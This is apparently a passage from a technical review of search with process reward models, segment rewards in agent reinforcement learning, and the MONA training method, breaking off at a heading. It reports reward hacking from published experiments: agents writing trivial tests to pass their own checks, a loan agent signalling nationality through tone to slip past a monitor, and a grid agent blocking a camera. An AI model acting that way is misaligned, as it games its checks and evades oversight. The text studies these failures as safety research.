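On biology questions with Mistral and perplexity, the two best candidates had scores less than 0.1 apart in 44% of beam selections, which suggests that many choices were close to arbitrary. In 25 cases where a single sample was right and the widest search was wrong, the wrong path consistently had the higher score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for high scores will usually find a higher score than a single sample, whether or not the answer is right.

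The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of errors in a score from the effect of leaving out what happens later. Perplexity measures how likely the text so far is under the model. Math-Shepherd's training labels come from sampled continuations, so its score contains information about what happens next. Replacing perplexity with Math-Shepherd's score may reduce noise, but it also changes the quantity that the search maximises.

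### Lookahead on MATH in 2024

An earlier paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), did vary the lookahead. It tested search methods with a PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems from the MATH data set, using a PRM that estimated the base policy's chance of success from each step. Looking one or three steps ahead generally did worse than the other methods at equal budget, although it should help in theory because the PRM then scores a state closer to the answer.

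One of the two explanations Snell and colleagues give is that lookahead uses up the sampling budget. They count a search with $N$ candidates and $k$ steps of lookahead as $N(k+1)$ samples, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates with three-step lookahead. Lookahead could improve every choice and still perform worse overall because it has fewer candidates to choose from.

The other explanation is that the searches exploited errors in the PRM. Some produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. These solutions apparently scored well without being correct. Snell and colleagues suggest that lookahead search did worst because it was the strongest optimiser.

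The comparison at equal budget doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A fairer test of exploitation would keep the number of candidates equal, for example by comparing lookahead search at a budget of 256 with plain beam search at 64. If lookahead wins, its problem is the extra compute it uses. If it still loses, the longer simulations are making the choices worse.

The best evidence for exploitation comes from searches without lookahead, because the extra compute that lookahead uses can't explain their results. On the easier problems, plain beam search got worse as its budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On harder problems, beam search kept its advantage over best-of-N, and on the hardest ones no method made much progress. One possible reason is that the base model already solves most easy problems, so a strong search can improve results only slightly there, while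 the PRM's mistakes can hurt them more.

The PRM's training data mattered too. When Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on a public data set of solutions written by GPT-4, even best-of-N could exploit it. They suspected that the PRM was unreliable on PaLM 2's solutions because they looked different from GPT-4's.

These results are old and cover only one model and one PRM. FLARE later gained from lookahead on knowledge-graph questions, where three steps often reached the answer. But in 2025 Cinquin and colleagues found a pattern similar to Snell's, in which tree searches used far more computation than best-of-N and did no better.

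### Keeping different candidates

If similar candidates share the same errors, a beam full of near-copies is risky, because a PRM that overrates one overrates them all. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, therefore choose the candidates to keep as a group. Their method, maximin search, maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \; - \; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j \in S} K_{ij}},$$

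where $S$ is the group, $s_i$ is the PRM's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates, from 0 to 1. The penalty is the largest total error the group could have if similar candidates have similar errors and $B$ limits how large those errors can be.

Suppose the search keeps two of three candidates. Two are nearly identical patches with scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and the third is an unrelated idea with a score of 0.70. With $B = 0.2$, the two patches get $1.59 - 0.2\sqrt{4} = 1.19$. The better patch and the unrelated idea get $1.50 - 0.2\sqrt{2} = 1.22$, so the search keeps that pair.

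Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models on four sets of math problems, at two budgets each. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 comparisons. With Phi-3.5-mini on MATH-500 and a budget of 64, it solved 70.2% of the problems, compared with 66.4% for ordinary PRM-guided beam search and 65.8% for best-of-N.

The reported average improvement over ordinary beam search, 17% to 35%, is relative, and the largest gains come from competition sets with only 30 problems. On a set that size, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% doubles the success rate but means solving little more than one extra problem.

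They also added random noise to the PRM's scores and left the search otherwise unchanged. On 100 problems, noise with a standard deviation of 1 caused a relative drop in accuracy of 12.7% for ordinary beam search and 1.4% for maximin search. This is direct evidence that score error can hurt a search with a fixed horizon. The evidence is limited because the sample is small and the paper gives two different figures, 76% and 71%, for the noise-free accuracy of ordinary beam search.

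Joo and Klabjan also prove that the risk of a wrong choice compounds with depth, as execution errors do in the $p^t$ formula. At each step, a greedy search may move to a state from which success is impossible. But a model that can write "the last step was wrong" and start over, or an agent that can undo its edits, rarely reaches such a state.

### A guarantee for beam search

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search without a PRM. The search ranks partial texts by how likely they are under the base model, and a reward model scores only the finished texts. It estimates each token's probability by drawing $N$ samples and counting.

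This estimate can be badly wrong for rare tokens. If a token with a true probability of one in a million turns up once in 100 samples, its estimate is 1%. With a large enough vocabulary, some rare tokens will always be overestimated this way, and they can push the right one out of the beam. He and colleagues construct a case in which the right token has probability $1/C$ at each step and the search loses the right answer at least half the time unless $N$ exceeds $C^2/16$. The proof needs $C$ to be at least 50 but far below the fourth root of the vocabulary size, so the vocabulary must have far more than 6 million tokens. Real vocabularies are much smaller, so the result is more relevant to searches over whole sentences or actions.

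They fix this by discarding every token whose estimated probability is below a threshold. The required number of samples then grows roughly in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$. The threshold in the theorem depends on the unknown probability of the right token, so in practice they use a fraction of the highest estimated probability.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is more likely than any other text of that length by a fixed margin. Greedy decoding with exact probabilities would then already find the best answer, since the right token is always the most likely one. The theorem therefore solves an estimation problem but doesn't address myopia, because its assumption rules myopia out.

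Using the reward model to make the final choice adds a loss of up to $2\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's error and $\bar C$ is the product of the values of $C$ over all steps. If the right token has probability one half at each of 37 steps, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is below about one in a million. More samples do not reduce this term. The experiments, which mostly used a synthetic model, confirmed that the filtered search degraded less than best-of-N as tasks became longer.

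### Telling a missing future from a wrong estimate

An experiment on a repair agent could test the two explanations against each other. The researchers would save the agent's state at many points in real runs and have it choose among the same eight candidates each time.

They would then use the same PRM throughout and vary the depth, scoring each candidate immediately and again after one, three and ten further steps. These steps should run in restored copies of the project, so that wrong predictions of the environment don't affect the results. To avoid the ambiguity in the MATH experiment, they should keep the number of candidates the same at every depth and record the compute separately.

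The next test would keep the depth at zero and use a better score. The new score has to measure the same quantity as the old one, or the test would repeat the problem with perplexity and the PRM. If the PRM estimates the base policy's chance of success, its replacement could be the actual success rate over 16 or 64 continuations sampled from that policy.

| More depth helps | A better score helps | Likely explanation |
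|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The score leaves out the future |
| No | Yes | The score includes the future but estimates it badly |
| Yes | Yes | Both, or a score that is more accurate later on |
| No | No | Something else, such as poor candidates or faulty execution |

The third row is the hardest to interpret because lookahead can help even when the fault lies in the estimate. With the late score from the binary example, one step of lookahead restores the missing information. So an improvement from lookahead may only mean that the same score is more reliable a few steps later, and does not prove that the score left out the future.

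Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Ma and colleagues kept a hand-written progress measure fixed and nearly doubled an agent's success on household tasks by having it look six more steps ahead. Joo and Klabjan kept the search fixed and made the score less accurate. Neither experiment varied both the search and the score on the same tasks, and the mathematics problems that Joo and Klabjan used have no environment that could respond in ways the agent did not predict.

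## Training agents on segment rewards

Training on segment scores changes the model's weights, whereas a score used at run time affects only one choice. A flawed segment reward in training can therefore make an agent myopic even on tasks where no scorer is running. However, a learning algorithm can use segment rewards to learn faster and still maximise the return of the whole run.

### What the learner maximises

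Most of the methods in this section use a policy gradient. The agent completes several runs, and the algorithm then moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the run went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely. What the agent learns depends on which rewards count towards $A_t$. The full return counts everything from step $t$ to the end of the run, while the truncated return stops after $n$ steps:

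$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shortens the horizon more gradually. At the first step of a 37-step run, the final reward counts for 16% of its full value when $\gamma = 0.95$ and 70% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A segment-level advantage is a segment's return minus the average return of comparable segments. Subtracting an average lowers the variance and doesn't bias the learner, provided the average doesn't depend on the actions it is compared with. But if the segment's return contains only its own rewards, the learner ignores later consequences. In the patch-or-test example, the full return favours the test (1.35 against 1.1), while the first reward alone favours the patch (0.9 against 0.4). (MONA, a safety method, limits the return in this way on purpose.)

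Outcome rewards have the opposite problem: they measure the right thing but are noisy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several runs of the same task, compares each outcome with the group's average, and gives every step of a run the same advantage. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in ALFWorld by looking at actions that the agent took in the same state in several runs. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received a positive advantage in one run and a negative one in another. These contradictions would average out over enough runs, so they slow learning but don't train the agent towards the wrong goal.

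### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

*Proof that the best policy stays the same.* Add up the discounted extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

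$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes, meaning that every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all final states have potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. $\square$

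With $\gamma = 1$ and a prediction of success as the potential, $F$ is the progress $\delta_t$ that success-aware critics such as SCALE use.

The proof applies to a learner that maximises the full return. Suppose the potential reflects how finished the code looks, so it is 0.8 after the patch, 0.1 after the test, and 0 at the start and the end.

| First segment | Shaped reward now | Shaped reward later | Total |
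|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 1.7 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| Write a reproducing test | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, so a learner that maximises the full return still prefers the test. But a learner that maximises only the first segment now prefers the patch by an even wider margin. In general, the shaped return over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

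Apart from the constant $\Phi(s_0)$, this is the MPC objective with $\Phi$ as the terminal value. A learner that maximises one segment at a time therefore chooses correctly if $\Phi = V^{*}$. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, $\Phi$ only needs to rank the next states in the same order as $V^{*}$. When segments also earn rewards, the gaps between potentials matter too. Potentials of 0.2 after the patch and 0.3 after the test are in the right order, but the learner would still choose the patch, which scores 1.1 against 0.7 for the test.

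### When extra steps pay better than success

Suppose a repair agent earns 0.1 for each step a judge finds sensible and 1 for passing the tests. An agent that repairs the program in 10 steps earns 2. An agent that rereads files until it reaches a 75-step limit can earn 7.5 without repairing anything, because each reread may be sensible on its own. The quick repair earns more only if the reward per step is below 1/65, or about 0.015. Even then, an agent that knows how to repair the program would earn more by rereading files first.

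Rewarding progress has the same weakness if the agent keeps the reward after losing the progress. An agent that earns 0.2 each time a failing test starts to pass can break the test and repair it to earn the reward again. Potential-based shaping prevents this. If the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ and back, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-(1-\gamma^2)\,\Phi(s)$, which is zero when $\gamma = 1$ and negative when $\gamma < 1$ and $\Phi(s) > 0$.

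Sometimes developers want longer runs. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus for tool calls, because a reward for the answer alone gives them little reason to keep exploring. The bonus has a cap, and an agent gets it only if its answer also earns some reward. Extra tool calls therefore can't make up for a wrong answer, although a successful agent can still pad its run up to the cap.

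An agent can run long for reasons other than exploiting step rewards. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at different horizon lengths. On one text-editor task, the agent trained at the 8K setting succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13.0 episodes per run, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23.1. In failed runs on a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then broke the script or kept repeating the same correction. The 16K agent had learned to keep going, which helped on tasks that required recovery from errors.

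### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that rewards partial progress towards a reference solution. For a mathematics problem, the method works as follows.

1. A language model reads the reference solution and lists its reasoning points, which are intermediate results such as a lemma. The last point is the final answer.
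2. The system divides the agent's attempt into segments, usually four chunks of equal length.
3. A judge model counts the points $\phi$ that the attempt has reached by the end of each segment.
4. Each segment's reward is the increase in $\phi$.

The rewards telescope, so over a whole attempt they add up to the number of points reached. With a naive count, some failed attempts would earn more than successful ones. If the reference has eight points, an attempt that reaches seven but never finds the answer would earn 7, while one that finds the answer by a different route might earn only 1.

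A rule called shortcutting corrects this by also counting a point as reached once the attempt has reached all the points that depend on it. Every point is a prerequisite of the answer, so a correct answer earns all eight points whatever route the attempt took.

**Proposition 4.1.** If some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under progressive point matching are the same as under the outcome reward.

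*Proof.* The expected total is the expected final value of $\phi$, which can't exceed the number of points $n$. It equals $n$ only if the policy reaches the answer with probability 1. $\square$

The reward is unbiased in this sense, but it can favor a less successful policy when no policy always succeeds. Suppose one policy always reaches seven of the eight points but never the answer, while another finds the answer half the time and otherwise reaches two points. Progressive point matching gives them 7 and 5 on average, so it prefers the policy that never finds the answer.

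Potential-based shaping would avoid this error, because it takes back all the partial credit when an attempt ends in failure. Fu and colleagues deliberately leave this credit in place, which is all the agent has to learn from on tasks it never solves.

#### Why it scales

If the agent reaches each point with probability $p$ once it has the prerequisites, its chance of solving a task with $n$ points is $p^n$, the same formula as for accumulated execution errors. At $p = 0.8$, about 1 attempt in 6 succeeds with eight points, but only 1 in 212 with 24. All the other attempts earn an outcome reward of zero. Fu and colleagues express the effect as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean of the gradient estimate divided by its standard deviation.

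| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio for $n$ points |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Proportional to $p^{n/2}$ |
| Points reached, same credit for every segment | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Points reached, separate credit for each segment | At worst proportional to $1/\log n$ |

The last two rows assume that success on different points isn't too strongly correlated. With separate credit, the ratio grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent problems but stays constant for a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

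Part of the last row's advantage arises because the analysis credits each turn with only its own reward, so the first turn of a chain gets no credit for the later points it makes possible. This makes no difference when the problems are independent. In a chain, however, the average gradient is no longer the gradient of the total reward. Proposition 4.1 is about the total reward, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the version with separate credit finds the best policy.

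In most of their experiments, the researchers add the outcome reward to every segment's reward, which partly restores the link between each segment's reward and the end of the task. When they removed the outcome reward, success on synthetic word problems with 24 operations fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to the untrained model's 5.7%. They explain that the outcome reward teaches the model to format its answers and to finish within its token budget.

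The full results for these problems, with Qwen3-1.7B, were as follows.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, same credit for every segment | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, separate credit for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Separate credit was slightly worse than the outcome reward on the shortest problems and much better on the longer ones. Rewarding correct segments was worse than the outcome reward at every length, as one would expect if correct steps often make no progress.

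#### Competition mathematics

The hardest test used 382 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved in 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each. The researchers trained the model with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tested it with 16,384.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| POPE, which starts some attempts from part of the solution | 1.2% | 6.3% |
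| Point matching without shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The model learned nothing from the outcome reward, but with point matching it improved measurably from almost zero. The benefit of shortcutting is less certain. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the version without it solved 4.1% of problems in one attempt, compared with 3.9% for the version with it.

Doubling the training limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens barely helped overall. At the higher limit, the model tended to guess an answer early and stop reasoning. Fu and colleagues suggest that training pushed it to finish within the limit. At 4,096 tokens it could not finish, so it learned only from intermediate points.

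Training on a set of easier problems with point matching raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on those problems to 25.8%, compared with 20.3% for GRPO. The gap was smaller on held-out problems, where point matching scored 45.9% and GRPO 44.1%, and on the 2025 AIME competition GRPO scored higher, 56.0% to 53.5%. Point matching therefore helps mainly where the outcome reward gives little signal.

The method also assumes that an agent never loses progress it has made. This is reasonable in a proof, where a proved lemma stays proved, but a repair agent can delete a working test or break code it has already fixed. The experiments included no agent tasks of this kind.

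### BEACON

BEACON, the method that Wang, Yan and colleagues developed, uses events in the environment instead of a reference solution. It divides each run at its milestones, which are changes that a program can detect, such as picking up an object or heating it. If the agent reaches milestone $k$ at step $t_k$, an earlier step $t$ in that segment earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t},$$

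where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for a milestone and $\gamma = 0.95$. The steps after the last milestone earn nothing.

These rewards are not potential-based, and their sum is larger for slower segments. With $R_{\text{ms}} = 1$, a five-step segment earns 4.52 in total and a ten-step one earns 8.03. BEACON corrects for this in the segment-level advantage by subtracting the average reward per step among the runs that reached the same milestone. If only these two runs reached it, the advantages add up to 0.26 for the fast segment and −0.51 for the slow one.

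BEACON then combines two scales of advantage,

$$A_t = A^{\text{run}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{seg}},$$

where $A^{\text{run}}$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole run and $\lambda = 1$. A good early action in a failed run thus gets some positive credit to offset the penalty for the failure.

The success rates below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on ALFWorld. GiGPO, the strongest other method, compares actions taken in identical states.

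| Shortest solution | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 actions | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| 5 to 7 actions | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| More than 7 actions | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter version succeeded on 90.0% of the longest tasks, up from 64.7% with GRPO. The smaller model improved from 56.8% to 75.6% on WebShop and from 21.1% to 45.3% on ScienceWorld.

The rise from 53.5% to 92.9% is weaker evidence about task length than it appears. The scores for the longest tasks are identical to those for one task type, which requires the agent to find and move two objects, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of task type. The evaluation used 128 tasks across six types and a single random seed. It also limited the agent to 30 steps, fewer than an average repair run takes.

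#### Training on one scale alone

When the run-level advantage was removed and the agent learned from segments alone, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below the 72.8% that GRPO reached without segment rewards. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that the agent can learn actions that achieve a milestone but lead to failure later, a form of myopia learned in training. BEACON's formula suggests another cause. Steps after the last milestone have no segment-level advantage, so without the run-level term nothing discourages the agent from wandering during those steps.

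On WebShop, segment rewards alone reached 67.9%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. WebShop's milestones are page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product, so they are better evidence of eventual success. This matches the condition for potentials, which says that a learner can rely on segment rewards alone if they rank states in the same order as the optimal value.

The position of the milestones mattered too. With randomly placed boundaries, the full method reached only 74.2% on ALFWorld, and with half the milestones missing it reached 82.8%. BEACON also assumes that what happens after a milestone depends little on how the agent reached it. This assumption can fail when the agent reaches the milestone with too few steps left to finish.

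### Step rewards from comparisons of whole runs

A web agent or a puzzle may offer no obvious milestones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, therefore learn step rewards from finished runs. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of runs, one better than the other, so that the actions in the better run become more likely. The reward for an action is

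$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before its latest update. An action earns a positive reward if the second model considers it more likely than the agent did.

The reward for a piece of text resembles a measure of progress. If $\pi_\phi$ matched the reward-weighted target distribution discussed under Cascade Reward Sampling, this reward would be exactly $U$ after the text minus $U$ before it, which is potential-based shaping. In practice, this holds only approximately, because $\pi_\phi$ learns from a limited number of runs and the agent's environment adds randomness.

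iStar normalises the step rewards across a group of runs and adds them to the outcome advantage, as BEACON does with its two scales. It also keeps updating the second model on the agent's latest runs, so the step rewards keep up with the agent's behaviour. Using models of 7 billion parameters and averaging over three seeds, Liu, Wang and colleagues obtained these success rates. RLOO is the outcome-only algorithm to which they added iStar.

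| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between seeds. The VisualSokoban result is more relevant to myopia, because the agent has to push boxes onto targets and can't undo some mistakes.

How the two rewards are combined also matters. In a test with one seed, iStar reached 89.1% on WebShop, compared with 81.3% when the researchers added the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages, and 76.6% with the outcome reward alone. They conclude that credit for a step should depend on final success. But iStar's formula only adds the step and outcome advantages, so a step in a failed run can still receive positive credit.

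In a third test, agents pursued goals in conversation, and GPT-4o rated the agents from 0 to 10. The paper reports gains of 14% and 48% on hard scenarios, but the scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points, from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These are relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

### Making the task shorter

Developers can also reduce the number of decisions between the start of a task and its reward. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of steps. The extra steps alone made training unstable, because the agent had more chances to make mistakes and the outcome provided less information about each decision.

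Macro actions, which combine several steps into one decision, and dividing the goal into subgoals both helped on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, according to the summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. A summary on the website labindex lists Qwen3-1.7B as the main model and reports that training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again.

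Macro actions shorten the horizon without truncating the return. If a repair agent runs four commands per decision, a run of 36 commands has nine decisions, and the final test result still counts in full. This makes training easier, but the agent has to commit to more commands at a time. An agent rewarded only for reaching a subgoal may reach it in a way that makes the rest of the task harder.

*h1* (2025) trains on short tasks first and gradually lengthens them. In a simplified model, the paper proves that the number of runs needed per update grows exponentially with task length when training directly on the full task with only an outcome reward. The gradual approach avoids this growth and is equivalent to training on the full task with a reward for every step.

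Kim and colleagues also found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often solve longer ones without further training. This doesn't always happen. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step workflows perfectly from worked examples but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with 16 steps. Even when the model received a correct history, its accuracy after the fourth step fell to 68.8% on the eight-step tasks and 50.4% on the 16-step ones, so earlier mistakes don't fully explain the failures. The model learned from examples rather than by reinforcement, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of Kim and colleagues.

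## Short-horizon training as a safety measure

The methods in the previous section try to add segment rewards without making the agent short-sighted, but some safety researchers want to shorten the training horizon deliberately. An agent that learns from later rewards can learn to test before it patches, but it can also learn to set up an exploit in one step and use it in a later one. For example, if the agent's own tests determine its final reward, training on the full return encourages it to write tests that are easy to pass.

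*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that removes this incentive, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns only from its immediate reward, and an overseer's forecast takes the place of later rewards. Paul Christiano proposed an earlier version of the idea, approval-directed agents, in 2014, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) analysed a proposal that is essentially the same as MONA.

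### What MONA removes from training

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of existing tests, earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each of them necessary. For example, an agent might write trivial tests and then write code that passes them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the full return. MONA trains it on

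$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent completes its runs as usual. The algorithm then cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. Rewards from step $t+1$ onwards never count towards the advantage of $a_t$.

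Process rewards alone do not have this effect. If training adds up the step scores of a whole run, the agent can still gain from an early step that inflates later scores.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the difference with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximises. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state, while under MONA they end at the current step. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action.

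### Three tests

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained each method on 649 problems with ten random seeds, using the same rewards for both. They then checked the code against separate, higher-quality tests.

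After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. A correct function would also have passed, but the wrong one earned slightly more reward because of the length penalty. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on the separate tests.

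MONA removed the agent's incentive to write narrow tests but added none to write broad ones, since the scorer ignored coverage. The model wrote broad tests because of its existing habits. It was also prompted to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

The second setting was a loan decision. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, earning a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average.

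Across five seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit and hardly ever triggered the monitor. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Swapping the nationality in the application greatly reduced this agent's score. The MONA agent earned about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its score.

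Agents can learn to hide their reasoning when training rewards them both for a task and for avoiding some behaviour, as Farquhar discusses in *Optimization around Control*. However, the monitor may not have taught the first agent to do this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

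The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. The exploit is to block the camera with a box and then push in both. The approval signal was the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, sometimes with added noise.

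In the experiment, the optimisation horizon ranged from one step to the full 50. With a one-step horizon and exact approval, the agent behaved as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though some horizons still worked without leading to the exploit. When the exploit required more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

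*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the released data for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary training produced the exploit in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the exploit occurred in 0% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. These results confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from an independent training run.

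Adjusting an agent's horizon does not reliably make it safe. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which a one-step agent earns a total reward of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. An agent can also stumble on an exploit longer than its horizon if the preparatory steps happen to earn reward within that horizon.

The MONA paper also tested a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such arrangements but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so MONA had no exploit to prevent.

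### Approval as a terminal value

In model predictive control terms, a MONA agent plans one step ahead and uses the overseer's approval as its terminal value. As with any terminal value, the agent is optimal if approval equals the exact optimal value, and at least as good as an expert if approval equals the value under that expert's policy. The terminal-cost theorem requires the terminal cost to satisfy an inequality, whereas MONA requires the overseer to judge the action without observing its consequences.

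Suppose a repair agent will earn its final reward by passing its own tests. It can write ten copies of an easy test, which its code is sure to pass, or ten varied tests and pass 70% of them. The overseer expects the easy tests to be of little use.

| First segment | Reward now | Value learned from outcomes | Approval | Total with learned value | Total with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
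| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The learned value in the table correctly predicts that the easy tests lead to more reward, so the agent picks them. In earlier sections, a more accurate value remedied myopia, but when the reward itself is wrong, a more accurate value makes the agent better at exploiting it.

Nothing in the mathematical form of approval guarantees short-sighted behaviour. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ that is zero once the task has ended, and define the reward

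$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The optimal action value for $R$ is exactly $M$ because the subtracted term cancels the value of the next state. An agent trained myopically on $M$ therefore has the same best policy as one trained on the full return of $R$, and that policy may well carry out long plans. Approval is distinctive because of where it comes from.

By that standard, many process reward models do not supply approval. Farquhar and colleagues rule out labels based on sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's, because those labels depend on outcomes. Such labels would also give a repair agent credit for steps that lead to a successful exploit. Human judgments of each step would count as approval, as long as the judges had not seen how the run ended.

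Farquhar and colleagues order the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect that the overseer should most often ask how useful the action is if the *agent* continues, without observing what it does next. In options that depend more on outcomes, the overseer consults a prediction market, finishes the task in a simulator or lets the agent finish it there. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

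An experiment in the loan setting tested one of the riskier options for approval. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though training was still myopic. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward.

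### The argument and its objections

The case for MONA rests on four premises:

1. The reward is sometimes wrong in ways that overseers cannot detect.
2. An agent trained on later rewards, or on a value learned from them, learns to reach states where the wrong reward is high.
3. An agent trained on immediate reward and approval learns only strategies whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.
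4. Bad single steps are easier to detect and prevent than bad plans.

#### Are outcomes the problem?

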